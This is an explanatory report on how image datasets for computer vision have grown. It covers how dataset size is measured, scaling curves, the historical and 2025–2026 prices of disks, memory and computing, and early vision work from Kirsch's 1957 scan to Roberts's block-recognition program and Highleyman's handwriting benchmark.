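# The growth of image datasets in computer vision, and what it says about forecasting AI progress

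## How the size and growth of an image dataset are measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from pictures, such as which animal a photograph shows, where a road runs, or whether a scan contains a tumour. Most computer vision programs are now made with machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Engineers give a program, called a model, a large collection of pictures, called an image dataset, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Early researchers worked with a handful of digitised photographs, while the largest training runs now use tens of billions of images.

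Accuracy rose while image datasets grew, so forecasters have tried to predict what later AI systems will be able to do by extending the trend in data or in computing hardware. Whether that works depends partly on how dataset size is measured, because the same dataset can look ten times larger or smaller in a different unit.

### From a picture to numbers

A digital picture is a grid of small squares, called pixels, each stored as a set of numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 1,024 pixels. Every pixel has a value for red, one for green and one for blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes one byte. The file lists a picture's 1,024 red values row by row, then the green, then the blue, for a total of 3,072 bytes. One more byte at the front holds the label, a digit from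 0 to 9 that stands for a category such as airplane, automobile or bird, so a program reads each labelled picture as 3,073 numbers.

A model learns from labels by repeated correction. It passes a picture's 3,072 colour values through layers of multiplications and additions to produce ten scores, one for each class. The training procedure measures how far the scores are from the label and shifts each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for each picture, usually going through the whole collection many times. Researchers measure accuracy on pictures kept out of training, of which CIFAR-10 has 10,000.

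Writing those labels costs money. A cheaper substitute is a weak label, which is text that happened to accompany a picture. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a set of counting guidelines for a database of machine-learning models, describes a collection of a million photographs from Flickr with the descriptions their owners typed when uploading them. These descriptions may not mention anything visible in the photograph. Training works mostly as before, except that the model learns to produce or match the text, much of which is noise.

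A model can also learn from pictures alone, with labels used only afterwards to test it. In one such method, self-distillation, two versions of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive differently altered views of the same picture, such as two crops. Training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's, and the teacher also changes as training goes on. The outputs can only agree if they depend on what the views have in common, which tends to be the content of the picture.

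### Bytes, images or information

The most literal measure of a dataset is the disk space it takes up, but this is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from it. An uncompressed 4K photograph (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) takes about 25 million bytes, 8,100 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. A model would not learn 8,100 times as much from it, because most of its pixels nearly repeat their neighbours.

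Compression removes some of the repetition in a dataset, so compressed size is a closer measure of content than raw size, but it depends on the compression program. CIFAR-10 takes up 184 million bytes in raw form, and the compressed download is only about a tenth smaller. A photographic format that discards fine detail could make the same images much smaller, by an amount that depends on the quality setting.

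Counting images avoids this problem, because the file format doesn't affect the count. But a 16-by-16 thumbnail counts the same as a 4K photograph, and two nearly identical frames from a video count as two images.

Ideally, a forecaster would measure how much information a dataset contains, but the classical definitions of information don't help much. Shannon entropy measures unpredictability. An outcome with probability P carries log(1/P) of information, and the entropy is the average of that over all outcomes. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, and no general procedure can compute it. Both give high values to pure noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal photograph with its pixels shuffled at random, which has high entropy but nothing for a model to learn.

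Finzi and colleagues propose a different quantity, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's training-error curve and the level at which the error finally settles. Epiplexity is much closer to what one wants to measure, but estimating it requires training a model on the data, and the result depends on the computing power available. Finzi and colleagues also warn that data with high epiplexity won't necessarily be useful for a particular task. A historical series would also be hard to build, because many old papers report little more than the number of images.

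In practice, people measure an image dataset by counting its images. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the example of bird photographs, where 100 different photos make a dataset of 100, however many times the model trains on them. For captioning systems, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* counts pairs of image and caption, so 82,783 photographs with five captions each count as 413,915. It also ignores rotated, resized or shifted copies of a picture, because making them adds little to the cost of acquiring the data. Language datasets are measured in words or fragments of words, so one can compare how fast text and image collections grow but not which is bigger.

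### Images that exist, images collected, images used, images seen

Even with the image as the unit, four quite different numbers can pass for the size of a dataset.

By far the largest measure is the data stock, the number of images that exist and that someone could in principle collect. It matters because it limits how large a dataset can grow. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the internet holds between 8 and 23 trillion images, when the largest training set had 3 billion. Its table also lists a median of 4.4 trillion, which is below that range, so the estimate is useful for little more than its order of magnitude.

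An experiment by Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, shows how the other three numbers can differ: images collected, different images trained on, and images seen, which includes repeats. They had a pool of 51.2 million satellite image tiles. They trained a model on the whole pool in one run and on a random 0.75 million tiles, about 1.5% of the pool, in another. Both runs processed 200 million images including repeats, so the model saw each tile about four times in the full run and about 267 times in the small one.

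The small run did better, averaging 92.2% accuracy on six classification tests against 89.1%. Satellites photograph the same ground repeatedly in different seasons and weather, so a pool like this contains many near-duplicates, and extra tiles may add little. Under a second testing method, the gap shrank to 0.76 percentage points. The result was different for ImageNet, a curated collection of 1.28 million photographs of objects. Halving that pool lowered accuracy by 4.65 points at 100 million images seen, though the half-size pool did slightly better at 20 million.

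"Dataset size" without further qualification means the number of different images a model trains on. Even technical writers sometimes confuse this with the number of images seen, which includes repeats. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the dominant formula relating data to performance, which researchers calibrated on language models, uses a single quantity for both. This does no harm when a model goes through its data once, because the two numbers are then equal, but vision models often go through theirs many times.

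### Converting growth rates

Authors give growth rates as orders of magnitude per year, as percentages or as doubling times. These are three ways of writing the same thing, provided the growth is steady. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a quantity grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then:

- it multiplies by 10^g each year, so the percentage growth is (10^g − 1) × 100;
- it doubles every log₁₀(2) / g years, or about 0.301 / g.

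Vision datasets grew at roughly g = 0.09 orders of magnitude a year up to 2022. Since 10^0.09 is 1.23, this is 23% a year. The doubling time is 0.301 / 0.09 = 3.34 years, or about 40 months, and a tenfold increase takes 1 / 0.09, or about 11 years. Villalobos and colleagues give a doubling time of 41.5 months, with an uncertainty range of 30.4 to 48.3 months. The ends of that range correspond to growth of about 31% and 19% a year, which agrees to within rounding with the 18% to 31% they state elsewhere.

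| Orders of magnitude a year | Growth a year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 72 months | 20 years |
| 0.09 | 23% | 40 months | 11 years |
| 0.12 | 32% | 30 months | 8 years |
| 0.30 | 100% | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.57 | 270% | 6.4 months | 21 months |

The last row corresponds to the 3.7-fold yearly growth that the research organisation Epoch AI gives for language datasets. Small differences between the rates near the top of the table compound into large differences in size. Over twenty years, growth of 0.09 orders of magnitude a year multiplies a dataset's size by 63, and growth of 0.12 multiplies it by 251.

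### The scaling curve

To get from the number of images to accuracy, researchers fit a curve. The usual form is

error = a × n^(−c) + e

where n is the number of images, a sets the height of the curve, c sets how steeply it falls, and e is the error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The idea is older than modern deep learning. In the early 1990s Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits deserved three weeks of training on all 60,000 examples. They trained it on smaller sets, fitted this formula, and predicted less than half the error of the older network. The full run came out close to the prediction.

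Suppose, hypothetically, that e is 10%, c is 0.3, and a model trained on a million images has a 50% error rate. That rate is 40 percentage points above the floor, e. Increasing n tenfold multiplies those 40 points by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half.

| Images (invented example) | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Extra images per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | | |
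| 10 million | 30% | 20 points | 0.45 million |
| 100 million | 20% | 10 points | 9 million |
| 1 billion | 15% | 5 points | 180 million |
| 10 billion | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 3.6 billion |

Each step adds ten times as many images as the step before and yields half the gain, so the number of images added per percentage point gained rises twentyfold each time. A larger c makes error fall faster, but the gains keep shrinking as long as c is positive. In published fits, c is often well below one, and it depends on how errors are counted. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports, for the same family of networks, an exponent of 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its five best guesses could be correct.

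The formula holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. As n approaches zero, the predicted error goes to infinity, which is impossible for an error rate. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) therefore uses a curve that starts from the error of a random guess. This fits a finding by Hestness and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet with fewer than about 25 images per class did little better than guessing. With larger datasets, a model can be too small for its data. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), an experiment with computer-generated pictures, the curve flattened beyond about 4 million images, or around 8 million with a larger model.

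As for the floor, part of it comes from the task and part from mistakes in the data. If one test label in fifty is wrong, a perfect model will still score 2% errors. The floor is also an average, which can hide a lot. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, reports that about a third of the questions stayed wrong at every scale tested, although a fitted floor can come out close to zero while some questions never come right. (What varied there was the size of the model and the detail in which it received each picture, not the amount of training data.)

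A scaling curve that fits existing results well may still predict new ones poorly. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained a model on a collection of 300 million images and fitted a curve to results from up to 500 million images seen, counting repeats. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a steeper curve with a higher floor passes through nearly the same points as a shallower curve with a lower floor. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 better predicted the results from one to two billion images seen. They advise judging a curve by how well it predicts points not used in the fitting, which seems sound.

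### Extrapolating an input and extrapolating a result

Dataset size is an input to training, and Villalobos and colleagues forecast it in two ways. One method extended the historical growth rate. The other started from projections of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the scaling laws they used, the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the data. Both methods give a number of images for a given year. Such a forecast can fail if money runs short, the supply of images runs out, or someone finds a way to train models with fewer images.

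Forecasting a result, such as an error rate or a test score, for a given date requires both a scaling curve and a forecast of dataset growth. The curve gives the error rate for a given number of images, but not the date when datasets will reach that size. Mistakes in either one carry through to the forecast. On the invented curve above, cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% takes ten times as many images. That would take about 11 years if datasets grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, and about five and a half years at double that rate. A forecaster could instead extend a straight line through past test scores, but those scores reflect better methods as well as more data, and the trend can't stay straight indefinitely because no error rate falls below zero.

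The full satellite run used 68 times as many different images as the small one, but it was less accurate. Someone who had predicted the increase in images exactly, and had assumed that more images meant fewer errors, would have wrongly forecast a rise in accuracy.

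## What cameras, storage and computing cost from 1956 to 2026

Building an image dataset and training a model on it takes cameras, storage and processors, all of which have become enormously cheaper since the 1950s. Falling prices can explain the growth of datasets, or help forecast it, only when an input is expensive enough to hold researchers back. Storage once was, but it stopped being a serious obstacle some time ago, and even the steep price rises of 2025 and 2026 haven't made it one again.

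### Storage

IBM shipped the first commercial hard disk drive to a San Francisco paper company in June 1956, as part of an accounting computer called the RAMAC. The drive held 3.75 megabytes on 50 large disks, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. That is enough for 19 uncompressed colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

Sources disagree on the price of the RAMAC disk. The Computer History Museum's *RAMAC actuator and disk stack* lists $45,000, and IBM cited $50,000 in 2006. StorageNewsletter, a trade publication, argues for a lower figure based on a 1979 table that compares the purchase prices of nine early IBM drives with their monthly rents. The most similar drive sold for 53 times its monthly rent. Applied to the RAMAC disk's rent, that ratio would give a price of a little over $34,000, and even the highest ratio in the table would give only $35,750. At $35,000 for the disk,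 a megabyte cost about $9,300, or about $89,000 in 2020 dollars.

The usual source for later prices is a list of disk prices compiled by John C. McCallum. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) publishes it for 1956 to 2023, in constant 2020 dollars per terabyte (a million megabytes), and its *Historical price of memory* (2024) does the same for memory chips from 1957. McCallum generally recorded the lowest price he could find at the time. He also included floppy drives, which were cheap to buy but not per megabyte. Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends both series to 2026 with Amazon listings. It leaves out the floppies and one disk array that cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives did in the same months.

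By May 2015, the lowest price McCallum had recorded was about $32 per terabyte, or $35 in 2020 dollars. A terabyte of RAMAC disks in 1956 would have cost $89 billion in 2020 dollars. The price fell by an average of 31% a year over those 59 years.

AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) gives a faster rate, a tenfold fall every 4.6 years, or 39% a year before adjusting for inflation. It gets this rate from two charts. One shows hard-drive prices falling by about six and a half orders of magnitude from 1985 to 2015. The other shows a fall of thirteen orders of magnitude from 1955 to 2015, but it can't cover disks alone, because it implies a starting price of $300 million per megabyte, roughly 30,000 times that of the RAMAC disk. It combines several storage formats, and its earliest points are probably the electronic memory of the time. For disks, the 4.6-year rule therefore holds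 only from about 1985. The hard-drive chart implies that a terabyte cost something like $230 million in 1985 (in 2020 dollars), so disk prices fell only about 19% a year between 1956 and 1985.

Disk prices fell fastest between 1996 and 2003, by 51% a year, when the amount of data manufacturers could fit on a given area of disk was doubling every year. The fall slowed to 34% a year from 2003 to 2010 and to 11% from 2010 to 2017. Floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in 2011, and *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*, which charts McCallum's data, shows the resulting bump in prices in early 2012. But the slowdown outlasted the floods, because density was growing more slowly. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) cites IBM researchers who put the recent growth in density at 8% a year. It also notes that new recording methods are slow to arrive. Seagate, one of the three remaining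 disk makers, demonstrated heat-assisted recording 23 years before drives using it began to reach customers.

Buyers' records confirm the slowdown. The online backup company Backblaze described its purchases in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, written before 2023. It paid over $0.11 per gigabyte in 2009, just under $0.03 in 2017, and about $0.014 for the 16-terabyte drives it was buying when the post appeared, a fall of about 17% a year after inflation. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, used eight years of receipts for the retail drives he buys each autumn for his home servers. He paid $18.00 per terabyte in 2018, $14.29 in 2021 and $12.50 in 2024, a fall of about 9% a year after inflation.

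Extending the 4.6-year rule from May 2015 to November 2024 gives a predicted price of about 27 cents per terabyte. Kretzschmar paid 46 times that. AI Impacts would not have made this prediction, because it noted in 2015 that prices had barely moved since 2011. The rule had held for three decades and across thousands of products, but it failed within a few years after the physical progress behind it slowed.

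Between 1985 and 2015, disk prices fell by about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year after inflation. Vision datasets typically grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, so the disks for a dataset growing at that rate would have become cheaper every year. Backblaze's prices after 2009 fell by only about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, so the disks for each year's larger dataset cost about as much as the year before.

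### Computing

The price of computing is harder to track than that of storage, because computers differ in more ways than disks do. A common unit is the gigaflop, which here means a speed of a billion arithmetic operations per second, rather than a total like training compute. HumanProgress' *vastly cheaper computation* puts the price of one gigaflop at $46.4 million in 1984 and $956 in 2000, both in 2018 dollars, and at $0.03 in late 2017.

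A hypothetical training job of 10^18 operations that has to finish in 30 days needs 386 gigaflops, assuming the hardware runs at full speed the whole time, though real hardware never does. A machine that fast would have cost about $18 billion in 1984, $370,000 in 2000 and $12 in 2017.

These prices imply that the price of a gigaflop fell by 49% a year up to 2000 and 46% a year afterwards, roughly halving each year. That is probably too fast to use as a general rule. The capacity of personal computers doubled about every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, which would mean a fall of 37% a year if the price of a computer had stayed the same. The cheapest gigaflops at widely separated dates can also come from different kinds of machine, such as a supercomputer and a graphics chip, and a chip's quoted speed depends on how many digits of precision the arithmetic keeps. Three prices also can't show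 whether the fall slowed for a few years in between.

Still, the trend in computing held up better than the one in disks. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had seven observations in 1965 when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep growing at a similar rate for at least ten years. Chip makers kept up exponential growth for more than half a century. The disk forecaster of 2015 had far more data and did much worse, so the length of a past trend doesn't reliably indicate how long it will continue.

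### Cameras and photographs

No equivalent of McCallum's list exists for cameras. Early researchers mostly digitised photographs with scanners that measured the brightness of a print or negative point by point. Laboratories often built their own, so many of these scanners never had a market price.

The first digital cameras are better documented, but they make a poor price series. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a prototype that took pictures of 100 by 100 pixels and needed 23 seconds to record one on a cassette tape, but Kodak didn't sell it. In 1991 Kodak began selling a professional camera with 1.3 million pixels for around $20,000 ($38,000 in 2020 dollars). In 1994 Apple released the QuickTake, a consumer camera with 640 by 480 pixels, for $749 ($1,300 in 2020 dollars).

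On those figures, the price per pixel fell from 2.9 cents to 0.4 cents in three years, nearly halving each year. But this compares a professional tool with a consumer gadget, so it is weak evidence of how fast either kind of camera became cheaper. Phones began to include cameras in about 2000, and after that most people no longer bought a separate camera. Taking another photograph costs a phone owner almost nothing.

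The number of photographs taken per year matters more for datasets than the price of a camera, but it is no better recorded. The commonly cited figures are industry estimates of roughly 80 billion in 2000, nearly all on film, and about 1.2 trillion in 2017, nearly all digital. If these are approximately right, the number grew by about 17% a year. The largest training set in 2022, at 3 billion images, would then have equaled about 0.25% of the photographs taken in 2017. Most of the rest are on private phones and accounts where nobody can collect them, though no one has a good estimate of that share.

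### How fast each price fell

The table puts the rates together, after inflation.

| Series | Period | Average fall a year | Where it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 1956–1985 | 19% | Slow from the start |
| Hard disks | 1985–2015 | 41% | From about 2010 |
| Hard disks, Backblaze | 2009–2022 | 17% | |
| Hard disks, Kretzschmar | 2018–2024 | 9% | Prices rose from late 2025 |
| Computing | 1984–2000 | 49% | |
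| Computing | 2000–2017 | 46% | Too few prices to tell |
| Cameras | 1975 onwards | No reliable figure | Unknown |

### What it costs to store three datasets

How much of this matters for image datasets is easiest to see with an example. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 bytes uncompressed. At that size:

- 1.28 million images, the size of the ImageNet training set, take 0.25 terabytes;
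- 5 billion images take 983 terabytes, or about 1 petabyte;
- 100 billion images take 19,661 terabytes, or about 20 petabytes.

The next table shows only the cost of the disks, in 2020 dollars, and excludes backup copies, servers and bandwidth. The 2009 and 2022 rows use Backblaze's prices, the 2015 row uses McCallum's and the last two use Kretzschmar's. The 2026 row is based on an assumed rise of about 29% in consumer prices since 2020.

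| Date | One terabyte | 1.28 million images | 5 billion images | 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $89 billion | $22 billion | $87 trillion | $1,700 trillion |
| 1985 | $230 million | $57 million | $220 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| 2009 | $133 | $33 | $130,000 | $2.6 million |
| 2015 | $35 | $9 | $34,000 | $680,000 |
| 2022 | $12 | $3 | $12,000 | $240,000 |
| November 2024 | $10 | $3 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
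| November 2026 | $21 | $5 | $21,000 | $420,000 |

In 1985, no laboratory could have afforded to store a dataset the size of ImageNet. By 2009, the disk space for it cost $33, far less than the labels. Smaller datasets had become affordable to store much earlier. On the 1985–2015 trend, a megabyte cost about $1.70 in 1993, so 60,000 handwritten digits at a kilobyte each would have cost about $100 to store. Training, which took three weeks, was surely a bigger obstacle than storage.

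In 2009, disks for billions of images were still a real expense, but a large company could afford them. Labelling 5 billion images would cost $50 million even at a hypothetical one cent per label, which is hundreds of times the price of the disks in any row from 2009 onwards. The failed forecast of disk prices would therefore have done little harm to a forecast of dataset size, because the 46-fold difference between 27 cents and $12.50 per terabyte applies to a sum that was already small.

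### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Western Digital, another of the three disk makers, said it was raising all its hard drive prices. Customers were by then waiting more than a year for the large drives that data centres use, according to the market-research firm TrendForce, cited in *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*. AI companies wanted space for training data, saved copies of models and records of what their systems had done, and the disk makers had reportedly added little factory capacity in a decade. They had also underestimated demand. A Seagate executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* said his team had expected storage demand to grow by less than 20% a year, but the actual rate was in the mid-20s.

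Average hard drive prices rose 46% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices*. In February, Western Digital's chief executive told investors that the company was "pretty much sold out" for the year, with firm orders from its seven largest customers, as BGR's *Your Old Hard Drives Are About To Be Far More Valuable* reports.

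Hard drive prices doubled for ordinary buyers. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that a typical 4-terabyte drive rose from about $120 to $240 in the year to September 2026, and an 8-terabyte one from $200 to $400. Kretzschmar's 20-terabyte model rose from $249.99 in November 2024 to $549.99 at the same shop two years later. That is $27.50 per terabyte, more than he paid per terabyte for his 10-terabyte drive in 2018, even after inflation. *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) cites disruptions to the helium supply as a cause separate from demand. Manufacturers seal helium inside high-capacity drives to reduce friction.

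Memory chip prices rose far more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of one common 2-gigabyte chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, about five and a half times as much. Manufacturers' revenue from this type of memory rose 369% in a year while shipments grew only about 4%, so nearly all the increase came from higher prices. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, and said on 6 November that they should rise faster in early 2027.

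The price of flash memory, the chips inside solid-state drives, followed a similar path but seems to have levelled off sooner. Contract prices rose 55–60%, 70–75% and 10–15% in the first three quarters of 2026, roughly tripling in nine months, according to TrendForce figures given in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. In October, one benchmark flash price stayed flat after rising for 21 months in a row. Kidwai (2026), in *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?*, expects solid-state drives to start getting cheaper in late 2027, but is less hopeful about hard disks, because Seagate has committed almost all its production through 2027 and Western Digital has agreements running into 2028.

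### Retail buyers and large buyers

Shop prices are a poor guide to what a company with thousands of drives pays. According to Kidwai, 90% of Seagate's capacity goes to data centres, under contracts that fix prices and models in advance. The terms are mostly private. The closest public guide to what large buyers pay is an index from the storage company VDURA, reported by Tom's Hardware. In that index, the price of a 30-terabyte hard disk for data centres rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, and the price of a solid-state drive of the same size rose from $3,460 to $22,600.

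VDURA sells systems that combine flash drives and hard disks, so it benefits from making all-flash storage look expensive. It also revised one of its 2026 flash prices from $10,950 to $17,500 after publishing it. Buyers without a long-term contract pay the market rate for hard disks, which may differ considerably from VDURA's price. The index is still good enough for a rough comparison. Prices here are not adjusted for inflation.

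| Type of drive | Period | Price per terabyte | Drives for 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TB hard disk, retail | Nov 2024 to Nov 2026 | $12.50 to $27.50 | $246,000 to $541,000 |
| 4 TB hard disk, retail | Sept 2025 to Sept 2026 | $30 to $60 | $590,000 to $1.2 million |
| 30 TB hard disk, data centre | Q3 2025 to Aug 2026 | $16.50 to $40.50 | $324,000 to $797,000 |
| 30 TB solid-state drive, data centre | Q3 2025 to Aug 2026 | $115 to $753 | $2.3 million to $14.8 million |

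VDURA's data-centre disk costs more per terabyte than Kretzschmar's retail one, and its price rose by a slightly larger factor, so the table doesn't show large buyers getting disks more cheaply. The two are different products, though, since data-centre drives have to run continuously. The main advantage of a long-term contract in 2026 may be that the buyer can get drives at all.

### Whether the rise can limit image datasets

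The rise in hard disk prices will almost certainly not stop image datasets from growing. At VDURA's prices, it adds about $470,000 to the cost of storing 100 billion images, and very few organisations could afford to train a model on that many. The images would fit on 656 of the 30-terabyte drives. Backblaze, which is not one of the industry's largest companies, had bought 265,332 drives by the time it published its records. A university group working with 5 billion images would pay about $27,000 for retail 20-terabyte drives instead of $12,000. That might delay a project, but a photographic format that shrank the files to a tenth of their size would cut the bill to $2,700.

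The example leaves out costs that are larger than the price rise. VDURA prices a complete 25-petabyte all-flash storage system at $51.6 million, while the bare drives alone would cost about $18.8 million. A system that mixes flash and hard disks costs $12.86 million, or around $10 million when scaled down to 20 petabytes, compared with under $1 million for bare hard disks. A company would notice spending $10 million, but would probably do it if it expected the extra images to be useful.

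Storage could become a constraint if researchers kept pictures at full size. An uncompressed 4K photograph takes 127 times as much space as one of the small pictures in the example. A hundred billion of them would fill 83,000 drives costing about $100 million, and drive manufacturers have already promised most of their output to other customers. Compression would greatly reduce the space needed here too, but a storage limit would probably affect the images' resolution before it affected their number.

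The rise in memory prices has a less direct effect. A training program can read images from disk a few at a time, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole dataset. Enough memory to hold all 1.28 million small pictures, for faster access, would have cost about $1,100 in October 2025 and $6,000 in September 2026. But every server contains memory, as does every AI accelerator, the specialised processor on which most large models train. Higher memory prices therefore raise the cost of training on each image, which could affect the size of datasets more than storage costs do.

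## 1957 to 2003: from single pictures to tens of thousands

In 1957 Russell Kirsch, of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), wanted to know what would happen if computers could look at pictures. He and his colleagues built a scanner with a rotating drum and made the first digital photograph by scanning a picture of Kirsch's three-month-old son into the bureau's computer. The scan measured 176 pixels on a side, according to NIST, and Science News' *Circling the square* attributes that size to the computer's limited memory. Each pixel was a single binary digit, black or white, as Kirsch told NPR in 2008, so the whole picture took 30,976 bits, or about 3.9 kilobytes, not much more than one CIFAR-10 picture.

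Scanners improved quickly. *Digitizing Pictorial Information with a Precision Optical Scanner* (Moore, Stark and Cahn, 1964) describes a machine at the same bureau that divided one aerial photograph into 2.98 million pixels, 96 times as many as Kirsch had, each with one of eight shades of grey. The researchers recorded two overlapping photographs on magnetic tape and worked on programs to match points between them, so that a computer could calculate the shape of the ground. This task needed only two photographs, so a larger collection would not have helped.

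Many early computer vision researchers wanted to get more out of a single picture, and they expected to do it by working out the right rules. A smaller group was already training programs on examples, but had far too few of them.

### How Roberts's program worked

Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the best-known early vision program. In *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, Roberts (1963) tried to recover the exact shape and position of solid blocks from a photograph. Mackworth (1976) describes the method in detail in *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems*.

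Roberts built three shapes into the program: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. The program could stretch each shape along its axes, turn it and move it, and could join several together to make a more complicated object. It then went through these steps:

1. It reduced the photograph to a line drawing.
2. It searched the drawing for groups of lines that could belong to one of the three shapes, such as regions with three, four or six sides that met in the right way. Stretching or turning a block doesn't change which faces touch which, and small changes of viewpoint don't change which faces are visible. The program therefore had to consider only a few typical views of each shape.
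3. When it found a candidate, it paired corners in the drawing with corners of the stored shape.
4. From at least four such pairs, it calculated how the shape must have been stretched, turned and moved to produce those lines.
5. If there were more than four pairs, it found the best fit and measured how far the corners still missed. A large mismatch meant rejecting the shape and resuming the search.
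6. If the fit was good, it deleted the lines it had explained and started again on the rest.

In a single photograph, a small block nearby can look the same as a large one far away. The program determined the distance by assuming that the object's lowest face rested on the ground.

Four pairs are enough because there are eight unknowns and each pair of corners supplies two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position in the picture. The stretching, the turning and the movement take three numbers each to describe, which makes nine unknowns, but the ambiguity between size and distance removes one.

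This is also why Roberts needed no training set. A learned model has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which can only be set using examples. His program had eight unknowns per object, and it calculated them from the photograph it was given. Roberts supplied everything else, including the three shapes and the geometry of cameras, so the program could recognise only what someone had described to it in advance. He used photographs of blocks to check the program, and more photographs would not have changed its behaviour.

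Later programs of this type had the same limitation. Falk's INTERPRET, from 1972, could recognize only nine objects of fixed sizes. Guzmán's SEE, from 1968, used rules about corners to group surfaces into bodies. When people found drawings that broke the rules, a programmer added new ones, so new pictures improved SEE only one at a time. Mackworth thought the constant need for new rules pointed to a basic flaw in the design.

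David Huffman and Max Clowes found a more principled replacement for such rules in 1971. They gave each line in a drawing of blocks one of four labels, for a ridge, a groove, or an edge that hides something on one side or the other. Where two lines meet, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of labels, but only six can occur at the corners of real solids. For one kind of three-line junction, only five of 64 can occur. A program can apply these limits across a whole drawing without using any examples.

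Mackworth explains that researchers chose blocks because they regarded a world of flat-sided objects as the simplest one that still contained the essential problems, such as lighting, support and objects hiding one another. They hoped to move on to softer things like teddy bears.

### The summer of 1966

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) proposed using the summer workers at his MIT laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". That was a little more modest than solving vision in one summer, which is how the project is often described. The project's programs would first divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They would then describe the shapes and surfaces of the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known objects.

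That last goal was still extremely ambitious, and reaching it for ordinary photographs took decades. The plan treated vision as a programming job that several people could split, and it didn't include a collection of example pictures. One of the programmers later said that his own write-up, *Summer Vision Programs*, was of no technical interest.

Two or three years later, the laboratory was looking for better measurements. In their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Marvin Minsky and Papert discuss three ways for a machine to judge distance: comparing two views, moving the camera, and finding the focus setting that gives the sharpest image. They note that comparing views works badly on blank surfaces and that moving the camera gives misleading results on shiny ones. All three methods need more pictures of the same scene, rather than pictures of many different scenes.

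### Highleyman's punched cards

Learning from examples is as old as Roberts's approach. In the late 1950s, Bell Labs wanted a machine to read telephone operators' handwritten tickets for long-distance calls, because clerks had to retype every ticket for billing. It gave the job to Bill Highleyman, who built a scanner. He and his colleague Louis Kamentsky also assembled a dataset that Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the first machine-learning benchmark. Fifty people each wrote the 26 capital letters and ten digits, for a total of 1,800 characters. The scanner turned each character into a 12 by 12 grid of black or white squares, a size Highleyman chose because a punched card has twelve rows.

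The whole collection came to 32 kilobytes, less than 1% of the capacity of IBM's RAMAC disk, so limited storage wasn't the reason it was so small.

Highleyman (2017) explains in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that his recogniser treated each digit as a point in a space of 144 dimensions, one for each square. For every pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, he looked for a flat boundary with the 3s on one side and the 8s on the other. Ten digits make 45 pairs, so he adjusted 45 boundaries, each step by step to reduce its mistakes. He used half of the handwritten digits for this and tested the recogniser on the other half, of which it got 73% right. Bell Labs ended the project and concluded that boundaries of this kind (linear decision functions) were unsuitable for handwriting.

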